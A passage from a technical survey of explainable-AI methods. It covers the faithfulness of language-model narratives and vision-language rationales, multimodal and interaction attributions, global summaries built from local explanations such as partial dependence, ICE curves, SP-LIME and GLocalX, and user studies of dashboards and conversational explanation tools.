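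*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) gives an example from credit risk. The generated text attributed a borrower's high risk to age, income and the purpose of the loan, although the scores showed that all three had lowered the risk. It omitted the size of the loan, which had raised the risk. This single case does not show how common such errors are.

Automatic checking can remove many errors in generated explanations. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), a language model extracted each feature's rank, direction and value from a draft. A simple program compared these with the SHAP table, and the writing model then revised the draft. The best combination, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, reduced the number of texts with errors by 90% after three rounds.

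Both teams use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the SHAP table, which is itself only an explanation of the model. If the SHAP scores misrepresent the model, a text that matches them perfectly will too. The chart and the text are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

### Do the sentence and the picture describe the same computation?

A program can compare a text explanation with the table of scores it is based on. The comparison is harder for a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and generates text, because its rationale and its heatmap may come from different processes. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, a model is asked whether a surfer is leaning forward. The generated sentence gives the reason that he is riding a wave, while the heatmap shows the lean itself. Both could be right, since a model might use both the man's posture and the fact that surfers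 usually lean. It is also possible that neither affected the answer.

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, treat the sentence as a model hypothesis and test it with an intervention:

1. The vision-language model answers a question about an image and then explains its answer.
2. A language model identifies the visual feature that the explanation cites, such as a yellow light.
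3. An image editor changes that feature, for instance by making the light green.
4. The vision-language model answers and explains again, using the edited image.

A language model then judges the result, giving one point if the new answer fits the change and one if the new explanation reflects it. The final score is the product of the two, so it is zero unless both checks pass. Across 120 pairs of images and questions, the average score of the five models ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which therefore failed at least one check about a third of the time.

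The scores depend heavily on which model identifies the features and judges the results. With the same image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did this and 0.555 when Qwen3-235B did. Ding and colleagues recommend using the more powerful language model. But language models tend to favour text from their own family, which is why Van den Bulck and colleagues chose a checking model from a different company. Ding and colleagues' test may therefore score Gemini too highly.

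It can also be too harsh. One example given to the language model replaces a firefighter's hose with a cello. The person is still wearing firefighting gear, so "firefighter" remains a reasonable answer even if the hose influenced the original one. The example also changes the firefighter from a man to a woman, although the instructions call for a single change. If the answer changed, it would be unclear which edit was responsible.

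This test checks only the sentence. Checking a heatmap would require a separate intervention, such as covering the highlighted region. If the answer changed in both tests, the sentence and the heatmap would each have identified something that affects the answer, but not necessarily the same thing. In the surfing example, editing the wave and editing the man's posture might each change the answer.

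Some researchers instead measure whether an explanation fits the image. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) points out that the usual scores for written explanations, such as how informative they are and how well they support the answer, ignore the image. It proposes two more scores, visual fidelity and contrastiveness. An explanation should at least fit the image, since a sentence about a dog that is not there must be wrong. But a true sentence about a dog's ears may have nothing to do with why a classifier labelled the dog "husky".

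In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) train a vision-language model with a reward for saliency maps that overlap with boxes people have drawn around the relevant parts of the image. They report better task performance and more faithful reasoning. The reward measures agreement with people, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, but the training may also make the model depend more on those regions. Comparing how much covering the regions changes the model's output before and after training would help to test this.

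### Models with several kinds of input

Agarwal argues that researchers should abandon the common practice of making a separate explanation for each kind of input to a model, such as a heatmap for the image and highlighted words for the text, because it is misleading. In one of his examples, a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. The heatmap highlights the lungs, and the text explanation highlights words about symptoms. A doctor would naturally conclude that the model had used both, but it might have ignored the X-ray and relied on a phrase in the notes.

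Separate explanations have two problems. First, they may not be on the same scale. If a program stretches every heatmap to the full range of colours, tiny influences look as strong as large ones. Second, they can't show interactions between inputs. For example, a shadow on the lung might matter only if the notes mention a cough. Agarwal includes Park and colleagues' system, PJ-X, among approaches that he considers tied to one architecture or little more than separate analyses side by side. This is slightly unfair, because PJ-X uses the image, the question and the answer to produce both explanations. However, neither explanation measures how the question changes the effect of the image.

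Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, address the problem of scale. Their method extends LIME by putting patches of the image, words and measurements into one list. It then fits a single weighted sum g(z) = β₀ + Σ βⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is 1 if part j is present and 0 if it is not. The fit minimises

(1/2N) Σ πᵢ(yᵢ − g(zᵢ))² + λ(1 − ρ) Σ τₘ‖βₘ‖₂ + λρ‖β‖₁.

The first term is LIME's weighted error over N altered inputs, where yᵢ is the model's output and πᵢ weights each altered input by its closeness to the original. The second term penalises each kind of input m as a group, which can remove the whole image or the whole text from the explanation. The third term removes individual parts. λ sets the overall strength of the penalties, ρ sets the balance between them, and τₘ adjusts for differences between the groups.

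In 24 chest X-ray cases, the weights gave average shares of 68% to the image, 26% to the text and 6% to vital signs such as heart rate. LEMON ran the image-text model CLIP about 2,700 times per explanation, compared with about 181,000 times for an earlier method called DIME. When Qin and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of the input first, the two methods' rankings had similar effects on CLIP's output, but LEMON's rankings varied more from one run to the next. LEMON also cannot measure interactions, because a weighted sum has no term for two parts acting together.

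Measuring the interaction between two inputs takes only four runs of the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pneumonia model gives a probability of 0.10 with neither input, 0.30 with the X-ray alone, 0.40 with the notes alone and 0.90 with both. Without an interaction, the last figure would be 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.60. The interaction is the difference:

0.90 − 0.30 − 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.30.

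If the model ignored the X-ray, the four figures might be 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.80. The interaction and the effect of adding the X-ray would then both be zero.

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) applies the same calculation to every pair of an image patch and a word, averaging over random selections of the other patches and words. A positive result means that the two contribute more together than separately, and a negative result means that they conflict or repeat each other. In one example, a model correctly answers "no" to the question "Are both dogs white?" about a picture of a white dog and a brown dog. The question interacts positively with the brown dog and negatively with the white dog. Wang and Wang suggest, reasonably, that the negative interactions filter out evidence for "yes". But the sign alone does not show whether an interaction helps, because negative interactions also predominate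 in some of their examples with wrong answers, where they interpret them as the model suppressing useful evidence.

Interactions may also be less common than Agarwal's argument suggests. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) compared four ways of combining microscope images and gene activity to predict the survival of patients with brain tumours, using data from 575 patients. Interactions made up only 3.0% to 4.8% of the total contributions, and the simplest and least accurate model had the highest figure. Even a model that multiplies the two inputs together reached just 3.7%. Separate explanations can describe a model well if it mostly adds up separate contributions.

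The percentages need some caution because the published formula adds the interaction to two Shapley values that already include it. When only the combination of inputs matters, the formula would normally give 33%, but Swift and colleagues report 99.7% for artificial data of that kind, so their program may calculate the percentage differently. Correcting the formula would roughly double the small percentages, to about 10% at most. Swift and colleagues also point out that separate networks process the images and the gene data before the model combines them, which may hide some interactions.

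The choice of replacement for a missing input matters even more. For one of the tumour models, Swift and colleagues measured an interaction of 3.0% when they used average values and 12.1% when they used zeros, which produced inputs unlike any real patient's. MultiSHAP also replaces missing image patches with zeros, so some of the interactions it finds may be artefacts of the blank patches.

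## How do explanations of single predictions add up to an account of the whole model?

Each explanation in the previous section covered one decision. To describe a whole model, analysts collect explanations of many predictions and then average them, pick out a few, merge them into a shorter list of rules, or summarise them by group. Each method discards some information, and interactions are especially easy to lose, because an input that raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others can have an average effect of zero.

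### Averaging curves and scores

One common average starts with a separate curve for every case. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, call these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Each one shows how the output for a single case changes as one feature varies and the others stay the same. The average of all the ICE curves is the partial dependence plot:

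PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) Σ f(v, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾),

where v is the value given to feature j, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ stands for the other features of case i, and the sum runs over N cases.

Another common average uses Shapley values. These can be positive or negative, so analysts usually drop the sign first:

Iⱼ = (1/N) Σ |φⱼ(x⁽ⁱ⁾)|.

The result, Iⱼ, is the global importance of feature j. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced a fast algorithm that calculates exact Shapley values for tree-based models, which made such averages practical for large datasets.

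### A model that multiplies two inputs

Take the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, where each input is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability. Only four input pairs are possible.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

To compute the partial dependence of x₁, we first set x₁ to +1 in every case. The output is then +1 in half the cases and −1 in the other half, so the average is 0. Setting x₁ to −1 also gives an average of 0, so the plot is flat. But the ICE curves rise from −1 to +1 when x₂ is +1, because the output then equals x₁, and fall from +1 to −1 when x₂ is −1.

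The Shapley values start from a base value of 0, the average output. Revealing x₁ first leaves the expected output at 0, because x₂ is still equally likely to be −1 or +1. Revealing x₁ second moves the expected output from 0 to x₁x₂. The average over the two orders is

φ₁ = (0 + x₁x₂)/2 = x₁x₂/2,

and the same calculation gives φ₂ = x₁x₂/2. Over the four rows, each input's Shapley values have a mean of 0 and a mean absolute value of 0.5.

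| View of x₁ | Result | False hypothesis it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Flat at 0 | The model ignores x₁ |
| ICE curve of a case with x₂ = +1 | Rises | Raising x₁ always raises the output |
| ICE curve of a case with x₂ = −1 | Falls | Raising x₁ always lowers the output |
| Mean Shapley value | 0 | x₁ contributes nothing |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 0.5, the same as x₂ | x₁ and x₂ have separate effects of equal size |

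The importance scores are consistent with the last hypothesis, because they would be identical for the model (x₁ + x₂)/2, where the inputs don't interact. The partial dependence plot rules that model out. If a model only adds up separate effects of independent inputs, the Shapley value of an input is the height of its partial dependence curve at that value, minus the curve's average height. A flat curve would then give a Shapley value of 0 in every case. Here the curve is flat but the mean absolute Shapley value is 0.5, so x₁ must interact with something. The ICE curves rise in every case with x₂ = +1 and fall in every case with x₂ = −1. This gives a better hypothesis, that raising x₁ raises the output when x₂ is +1 and lowers it when x₂ is −1, and running the model on the four inputs confirms it.

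Lundberg and colleagues also provide a more direct check, which splits each Shapley value into the feature's own effect and its interactions with other features. For x₁, the feature's own effect is 0, and its interaction with x₂ accounts for all of x₁x₂/2. In larger models, sampling noise can produce a small importance score for a feature that does nothing, so a flat curve with a small score is only a reason to look at the ICE curves.

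### What averages hide in real data

Goldstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in a clinical trial. They fitted a model to data from 156 patients with depression who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, and predicted their symptom scores after 15 weeks. The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat, as if the choice made no difference. But the ICE curves showed that switching a patient from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by −3 to +3 points, depending on the patient. Colouring the curves by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

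To test whether the treatment interacted with other features, Goldstein and colleagues made 19 more plots from simulated data without that interaction. The real plot stood out clearly among the 20, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. But they had already seen the real plot, so they were not ideal judges. The test also covers interactions with any feature, so it provides little support for the specific finding about marriage.

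Different plots of the same interaction can also show different details. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design* examined a function containing the term 10 sin(πx₁x₂).

In this 2025 paper, ICE curves and Shapley plots both showed the interaction, but only the ICE curves made it immediately clear that the two inputs have little effect when both are small.

Averages also mix up how large an effect is with how common it is. Suppose an abnormal blood test adds 2.0 to the risk scores of 1% of patients and nothing to anyone else's. Its average importance is 0.02, the same as for a feature that shifts everyone's score by 0.02. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths among 14,407 people and plotted each person's Shapley values as separate dots instead of one bar per feature. Some medical measurements with low overall importance had very large effects on a few people,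 nearly always raising their predicted risk.

An average can also hide a fault. Lundberg and colleagues deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data for a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. The swap was not visible in the model's average error. But when they used Shapley values to divide the error among the features, the plot for one of the rooms clearly showed when the swap began.

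Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. The model x₁·x₂ then outputs +1 for every real case, but the partial dependence plot stays at 0 because half of its average comes from combinations that never occur. Goldstein and colleagues trained a model on data in which two inputs were never both positive, and its ICE curves still rose steadily through the empty region. They recommend marking each case's actual value on its curve so readers can see where the data end. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises showing ICE curves alongside partial dependence, or drawing a separate plot for each level of a second feature. This helps with interactions, but the separate plots can still include unrealistic combinations.

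### Choosing a few representative cases

SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced together with LIME, avoids averaging by showing a few complete local explanations. It first gives each feature an importance score based on the size of its weights across all the explanations,

Iⱼ = √(Σ |Wᵢⱼ|),

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight of feature j in the explanation of case i. It then looks for a small set of cases whose explanations together include the most important features. The program adds one case at a time, always the one that contributes the most importance not yet covered.

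Suppose a loan model's scores are 3 for income, 2 for debt, 1.5 for occupation and 0.5 for postcode, and a reader has time for two cases. Applicant A's explanation uses income and debt, B's uses income and occupation, and C's uses debt and postcode. The program picks A first, which covers 5 points, and then B, which adds 1.5, whereas C would add only 0.5. The reader therefore doesn't learn that the model sometimes uses postcodes, which may be the most worrying thing about it.

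The method can also miss interactions because it ignores the sign of the weights. If it used the Shapley values from the x₁·x₂ example, any one of the four cases would cover both inputs, and a second would add no coverage. A reader who saw only the case (+1, +1) might conclude that both inputs raise the output. Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to choose cases for images, where a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

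In *ExplainReduce*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) select local explanations by a stricter standard, requiring the chosen simple models to reproduce the original model's outputs together. They report that as few as five are enough for many problems. For x₁·x₂, the two models "the output is x₁" and "the output is −x₁" would be enough, but a reader would still need to know which one applies to a new case.

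### Merging local rules

Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, combine local rules into a smaller set that imitates the whole model. Their starting rules come from LORE, a method that fits a decision tree to artificial cases around the original one and takes a rule from the tree. GLocalX then works as follows:

1. It treats each rule as a separate rule set and measures how similar every pair of sets is: the number of cases that both cover, divided by the number that at least one covers.
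2. It tries to merge the most similar pair. Where rules agree on the outcome, it *joins* them by loosening their conditions. Where they conflict, it *cuts* the less accurate rule back to reduce the overlap.
3. It keeps the merger if this improves, or at least does not worsen, a score that rewards agreement with the model and short rules. Otherwise it tries the next pair.
4. It repeats these steps until no merger helps, and then discards the rules that agree least with the model.

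For example, joining the rules "refuse office clerks aged 50 or over" and "refuse anyone aged 40 or over" gives "refuse anyone aged 40 or over". Joining can also go beyond the evidence. If one rule covers ages 20 to 30 and another covers 50 to 60, the joined rule covers everyone from 20 to 60, including people between 30 and 50, whom neither rule covered.

Cutting can remove too much. In an example from Setzu and colleagues, one rule refuses loans of at least 10,000 to unemployed people aged 25 or over, and another accepts managers aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. After the cut, the second rule accepts only managers aged 20 to 25 who ask for between 8,000 and 10,000. The cut was unnecessary, because nobody is both unemployed and a manager and so the rules did not conflict. But the second rule no longer covers a 30-year-old manager asking for 9,000.

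Setzu and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of unseen cases in which the rules give the same output as the model. The table compares GLocalX with the full collection of local rules and with a small decision tree trained directly on the model's outputs. The number of rules is in brackets.

| Data and model | GLocalX | All local rules | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS), random forest | 0.870 (6) | 0.658 (1,515) | 0.886 (30) |
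| Reoffending (COMPAS), neural network | 0.759 (3) | 0.627 (1,515) | 0.780 (30) |
| Income, neural network | 0.912 (5) | 0.880 (6,838) | 0.908 (28) |
| Tax fraud, random forest | 0.854 (26) | 0.794 (2,013) | 0.836 (28) |
| Credit, random forest | 0.786 (2) | 0.766 (210) | 0.796 (28) |

Merging clearly works better than collecting all the local rules, which contradict one another on many cases. GLocalX has about the same fidelity as the small tree, so its main advantage is that it usually needs far fewer rules, although each one tends to have more conditions. Cases that no rule covers get the most common label by default, so some of the fidelity may come from that default.

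The six rules for the COMPAS random forest give a different outcome from the model on about 84 of the 649 test cases. They are also harder to read than one would expect of six rules, because three are special cases of another rule with the same outcome. These three matter only when rules conflict, since the most accurate rule then determines the outcome. The printed outcomes also appear to be swapped. The rules label men under 45 with four or more prior offences "non-recidivous", although people in the "recidivous" group had almost ten prior offences on average.

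A rule for an unusual group can disappear when GLocalX merges it with a broader one or discards it at the end. But keeping more rules doesn't always improve fidelity. For the same random forest, a version with 27 rules had a fidelity of 0.829, compared with 0.874 for a version with six. *CFIRE* (2025), which presents a newer method that also builds global rules from local explanations, reports that the choice of local method can strongly affect the quality of the final rules.

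### Splitting the cases into regions

Regional methods calculate averages within groups of similar cases. R-LOCO, the method in *Regional Explanations*, groups cases by how much worse the prediction for each one becomes when a given feature is left out of the model.

In one test, the output was X₁ + X₂ when a sixth feature was zero or negative, and X₃ + X₄ when it was positive. R-LOCO identified 97% of the features that mattered in each case, compared with 53% for LIME and 41% for Shapley values. Shapley values scored low partly because they measure something different. They compare a case with the average over all cases, including those where the other formula applies, so they give X₃ a share even when the output is X₁ + X₂. That share may mislead a reader who wants to know what would change this particular output.

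R-LOCO fails on x₁·x₂ because leaving out either input makes the prediction equally bad in all four cases, which puts them all in one group. *Regional Explanations* acknowledges the problem for a closely related function and suggests also recording whether the prediction becomes too high or too low. Here, that extra number is the output itself, so R-LOCO would still group (+1, +1) with (−1, −1), although raising x₁ increases the output in the first case and decreases it in the second.

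*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for regions in which different explanations agree. It splits the cases with a decision tree, choosing each split to reduce the gap between, for example, the individual curves and their average. For x₁·x₂, the mean squared gap for x₁ is 1 over all cases. Splitting on x₂ reduces it to 0, because all the curves within a region are then the same. Splitting on x₁ works just as well and gives a description in terms of x₂, so even this simple model has two equally good regional accounts.

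Herbinger and colleagues also tested GRANITE on a model of hourly bicycle rentals. The working-day feature affected the predictions only through interactions, as x₁ does in x₁·x₂. Using up to two regions left 30% of the original gap between the individual curves and their average. Using up to four left 12%, and up to eight left 4%.

GRANITE can also look for regions where correlations matter less, by comparing partial dependence with an average that uses only realistic combinations of features. Using up to eight regions reduced the gap between these averages to 11% of its original size in the bicycle model and to 16% in a random forest trained on the same data.

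More regions make the averages more accurate but the account longer. Herbinger and colleagues note that the method works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends, and that gradual changes may require many regions. Rare behaviour also remains a problem. They required each region to contain at least 20 of their 1,000 cases, so a pattern that affects fewer than 2% of the cases cannot have its own region.

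## How does a user move from one view of a model to the next?

People who read one explanation of a model often have another question. A bank employee who learns that a loan model relies mainly on income may ask why it refused one applicant with a high income, and then whether the training data contained many applicants like this one. Researchers have supported such sequences of questions with stored proofs, rules about which plot can follow which, and chatbots.

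### From a general rule to a picture

Finzel, Tafler and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation as a process*, built a dialogue around a small model that decides whether one living being would track down another. They wrote down background knowledge as facts, such as "Bobby is a rabbit", and added rules for reasoning from them. With these rules, a program can work out that a fox is a living being by following a chain of ever broader categories. They then gave eight positive and eight negative examples to Aleph, the inductive logic programming system that Rabold also used for the stone graves. In the examples, Bobby tracks down a dandelion, but the dandelion does not track down Bobby, and Argo the dog does not track down itself. Aleph learned two rules:

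- A tracks down B if A is a carnivore and B is a herbivore.
- A tracks down B if A is a herbivore and B is a plant.

To classify a pair of beings, the program tries to prove from the rules and facts that one tracks down the other. If the proof succeeds, the program stores its steps in an *explanatory tree*, with the conclusion at the top and the reasons for each statement directly below it. Users move through the tree by asking questions. For Bobby and the dandelion, the steps are roughly these:

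1. The user asks what "tracks down" means and gets a global explanation, which is a learned rule in words.
2. The user asks why Bobby tracks down the dandelion. The local explanation is the second rule with the names filled in: Bobby is a herbivore and the dandelion is a plant.
3. The user asks why Bobby is a herbivore. One level further down, the reason is that Bobby is a rabbit and rabbits are herbivores.
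4. "Bobby is a rabbit" is a stored fact, so there are no more reasons to give. The user can ask for a picture, or go back up the tree and ask about the dandelion.

These explanations are faithful in a way that a LIME heatmap is not, because the proof is the computation that produced the answer. But only the two "tracks down" rules come from the training examples. The deeper reasons come from facts that people wrote, so they reflect what the researchers know about rabbits and reveal nothing more about what Aleph learned. Unlike a saliency map, the picture just illustrates the word "rabbit" for the user, and the model never processed it.

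Another limit is that a tree can be built only from a successful proof. The model correctly outputs that Fluffy, a herbivore, does not track down Argo, but there is no tree to explain why. A near miss, an example that only just falls outside a category, could help. Fluffy does track down clover, and comparing the two cases would show that the being tracked down has to be a plant. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) suggests that a global rule combined with a near miss might be the most efficient way to explain such concepts.

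Finzel and colleagues did not test the dialogue on users in 2021, though they announced a study on judging pain and emotions from facial expressions. *Human-Centered Explanations* (Finzel, 2024) describes how the group later adapted the dialogue to microscope images of the intestine. Doctors and students can ask why a sample received its diagnosis and call up pictures of typical conditions. One rule in this field assigns a scan to stage pT3 if it contains a tumour that touches fatty tissue. Finzel rates the dialogue as the most expressive method in the project, but this is a developer's assessment, and the article reports no user study of it. Finzel also concludes that even a model made of readable rules can be too complex to take in at once, so people may need to go through its reasons step by step.

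### Which view can follow which?

Most models don't come with a proof that the user can follow. For these, Baniecki and colleagues classify explanations by what they explain (one case, the whole model or the data) and how they explain it. An analysis of *parts* shows how much each feature contributes, a *profile* shows how the output changes with one feature, and a *distribution* shows how common each value is. An ICE curve is a profile of one case, and a partial dependence plot is a profile of the whole model.

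They then specify which explanations complement each other. In simplified form, their rules allow these moves:

| After looking at | The user can go on to |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution for one case | The ICE curve of a chosen feature for that case, or global feature importance |
| ICE curve for one case | A histogram of the feature, or its partial dependence plot |
| Global feature importance | The partial dependence plot of a chosen feature, or correlations in the data |
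| Partial dependence plot | A histogram, or a plot of the feature against the real outcomes |

Formally, this is a context-free grammar, which linguists use to describe how sentences are built. With the names simplified, the rule for continuing after an ICE curve is

AfterCurve → Histogram AfterCurve | PartialDependence AfterPartialDependence AfterCurve | ε,

where the vertical bars separate the options and ε means stopping. "AfterCurve" also appears on the right, so the sequence can go on for as long as the user likes. The grammar only determines which sequences are allowed. It contains nothing about which one would be most informative, or when the user has seen enough.

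The written rules also favour moving from the specific to the general. A sequence that starts with a single case can move on to the whole model and then to the data, but one that starts with global importance never reaches a single case. Users will sometimes want to go from the general rule to the individual example, as Finzel and colleagues' dialogue does. Someone who discovers a strange global pattern, for example, would naturally look for a case that shows it. In practice the restriction matters little, because modelStudio, Baniecki and colleagues' dashboard program, lets users switch freely between cases.

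Their main example is a model that estimates football players' market values from the FIFA 20 dataset. It values Cristiano Ronaldo at €38 million, and the user asks six questions:

1. *What affects this estimate most?* A feature attribution shows that his reactions and ball control raise it the most. Age is the only feature that lowers it.
2. *What if he were younger or older?* His ICE curve for age shows that the estimate differs more than threefold between the extremes.
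3. *How many players are his age?* A histogram shows that the vast majority are younger.
4. *Does age matter in the same way for other players?* The partial dependence plot shows an average fall of about fivefold.
5. *How are age and value related in the original data?* The user compares the partial dependence plot with the actual average value at each age.
6. *Which features matter most across all players?* Reactions, age and ball control do.

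The histogram shows that the data contain few players of Ronaldo's age, so the model's estimates at that point on the ICE curve may be poor. The fifth question is necessary because the partial dependence plot includes teenagers with the skills of experienced professionals, and real teenagers are probably less skilled. An analyst who stopped after the fourth question might wrongly conclude that young players are worth five times as much as old ones.

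### Do more views help people find mistakes?

Baniecki and colleagues tested a sequence of explanations on people with some training in data science. The model was a random forest that used 12 features, such as blood tests and chronic diseases, to predict whether patients in hospital with COVID-19 would develop acute kidney injury. Participants judged whether its predictions for 12 patients were right. Six of the predictions were wrong, so anyone who always trusted the model would have scored 50%.

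For each patient, participants answered the same question three times, with more evidence each time. The first screen showed a break-down plot, a feature attribution that, unlike Shapley values, adds the features in only one order. The second added an ICE curve for the most important feature. The third added Shapley values and an ICE curve for another, arbitrarily chosen feature. Global importance scores and partial dependence plots were available throughout, so only local explanations were added.

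The results cover 30 people. Another 15 started the questionnaire without finishing it, and Baniecki and colleagues excluded one who answered "I don't know" every time.

| | Break-down plot | ICE curve added | Shapley values and second ICE curve added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 52.2% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| "Definitely yes" or "definitely no" | 23.1% | 29.4% | 35.3% |

Accuracy rose significantly from the first screen to the last (p = 0.002 in a t-test), as did confidence (p = 0.004). "I don't know" answers fell from 12.8% to 5.2%. These counted as incorrect, so some of the gain in accuracy comes from people becoming willing to give a definite answer. Excluding "I don't know" answers, accuracy rose from about 60% to 69%.

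Nearly all the improvement came with the first ICE curve, which raised accuracy for eight patients and lowered it for one. The last screen seems to have made participants more confident without making them much more accurate. It raised accuracy for five patients and lowered it for three. For one patient, the share of correct judgements rose from 10% to 53% with the first ICE curve, then fell to 33% with the last screen. Confidence rose by about six points at both steps, and participants most often named the last screen as the greatest influence on their decision (35% of the time, against 28% for the first ICE curve).

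The experiment can't separate the effect of more explanations from the effect of more time, because participants always saw the larger sets later, after they had already thought about the patient once or twice. No group answered three times with the same plot, saw the explanations in a different order or got them all at once. Participants might have improved somewhat with the break-down plot alone. Extra time is less likely to explain why accuracy rose so much more at the second screen than at the third, though reconsidering an answer might also help more the first time than the second.

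The choice of patients may also have favored the full set of explanations. Three experts looked at all the explanations for 24 patients, and Baniecki and colleagues kept the 12 patients on which the experts agreed most, presumably those for whom the full set is unusually clear. The paper describes the participants as data science practitioners, but 27 of the 31 who finished were in their third to fifth year of university.

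Participants all followed a fixed questionnaire, as Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge, and never chose what to look at next. The study therefore provides evidence about adding explanations rather than about exploring a model interactively. Of the 21 participants who described drawbacks of the extra explanations, 15 mentioned the mental effort of analysing so many, and seven said the additional ones could distract from the most important factors.

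### Turning questions into operations

A dashboard requires users to know which plot answers their question. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, let them type the question instead. A language model translates it into a small programming language with operations for selecting cases, changing features, making predictions and producing explanations. Suppose a user of a diabetes model asks what would happen to its predictions for patients over 30 if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. In simplified notation, the translation is

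predict(change(filter(data, age > 30), BMI + 10)).

The program selects the patients, raises their BMI, runs the model again and puts the result into a ready-made sentence. The share of patients whom the model predicts to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. If the user next asks how important BMI is "for these people", another operation retrieves the last selection, so the answer covers the same patients. BMI has an average rank of 2.86 among eight features, behind glucose and a measure of family history. The user can also ask which patients the model tends to get wrong and receive a rule that describes them.

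Slack and colleagues tested the translation of questions into programs on questions that crowdworkers had reworded. The best language model, a fine-tuned version of T5, produced exactly the expected program for 63.5% of questions about credit, 66.4% about reoffending and 76.8% about diabetes. For questions that needed a combination of operations absent from its training examples, the figures were 44.6%, 24.1% and 51.2%. T5 is small by present standards, and a current language model would almost certainly do better.

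A wrong translation can be hard to notice. TalkToModel restricts the language model to valid programs in the small language, so a misunderstood question still produces a valid program, but one that answers a different question. The ready-made sentences offer some protection because they repeat the selection. If a user asked about patients under 30 and the reply included "on data with age greater than 30", the user could spot the mistake.

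The system also chooses which feature attribution to show. It compares several versions of LIME with a method for estimating Shapley values, and tests each by adding random noise to the features that it ranks highest. For a set of features m, the effect on the prediction is

Fudge(f, x, m) = (1/N) Σ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m)|,

where f(x) is the model's original output, εₙ is the nth sample of noise and m limits the noise to the chosen features. The program calculates this for the top feature, the top two and so on up to half of all features, and adds up the results. The attribution with the highest total wins, since disturbing features that really matter should change the output more. This spares users a technical choice, but it also hides disagreement. Unless they ask for a particular method, they see only the winner and do not find out whether another attribution ranked the features differently.

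Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard. Forty-five healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning answered ten questions about the diabetes model, five with each system. They could also answer that they were unable to tell.

| | Questions answered | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% |
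| Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| Machine-learning group, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% |

Healthcare workers answered about 79% of all questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. They and the machine-learning group took a median of 76 seconds per question with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features for a single patient. To answer these, users had to find the right tab, switch to local explanations and rank the features themselves.

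The advantage is large, but participants only had to look up facts about a model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49. They didn't have to decide whether a prediction was right. One participant from the machine-learning group also preferred to look at the data and draw their own conclusion rather than get an answer within seconds.

### Does conversation improve decisions?

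In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. A control group saw only the advice. The other four groups could also look at the same five kinds of explanation: Shapley values, partial dependence plots, counterfactuals, a decision path and a tool for changing the applicant's details. One of these groups used a dashboard, another used a chatbot with buttons, and a third used a similar chatbot that steered them towards the features they had considered important. The fourth could type anything to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.

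The table shows average results. "Kept a right answer" covers cases where the participant was right at first and the model was wrong. "Corrected a wrong answer" covers the reverse.

| | Final decisions correct | Kept a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 57% | 35% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 50% | 34 |
| Chatbot with buttons | 67% | 23% | 60% | 52 |
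| Steering chatbot | 64% | 26% | 52% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 11% | 48% | 62 |

Explanations made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Most of the over-reliance appeared with the dashboard, so conversation was not its main cause. But people who used the GPT-4 chatbot abandoned correct answers significantly more often than people who used the dashboard. The chatbot users also spent the most time on the task, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the difference.

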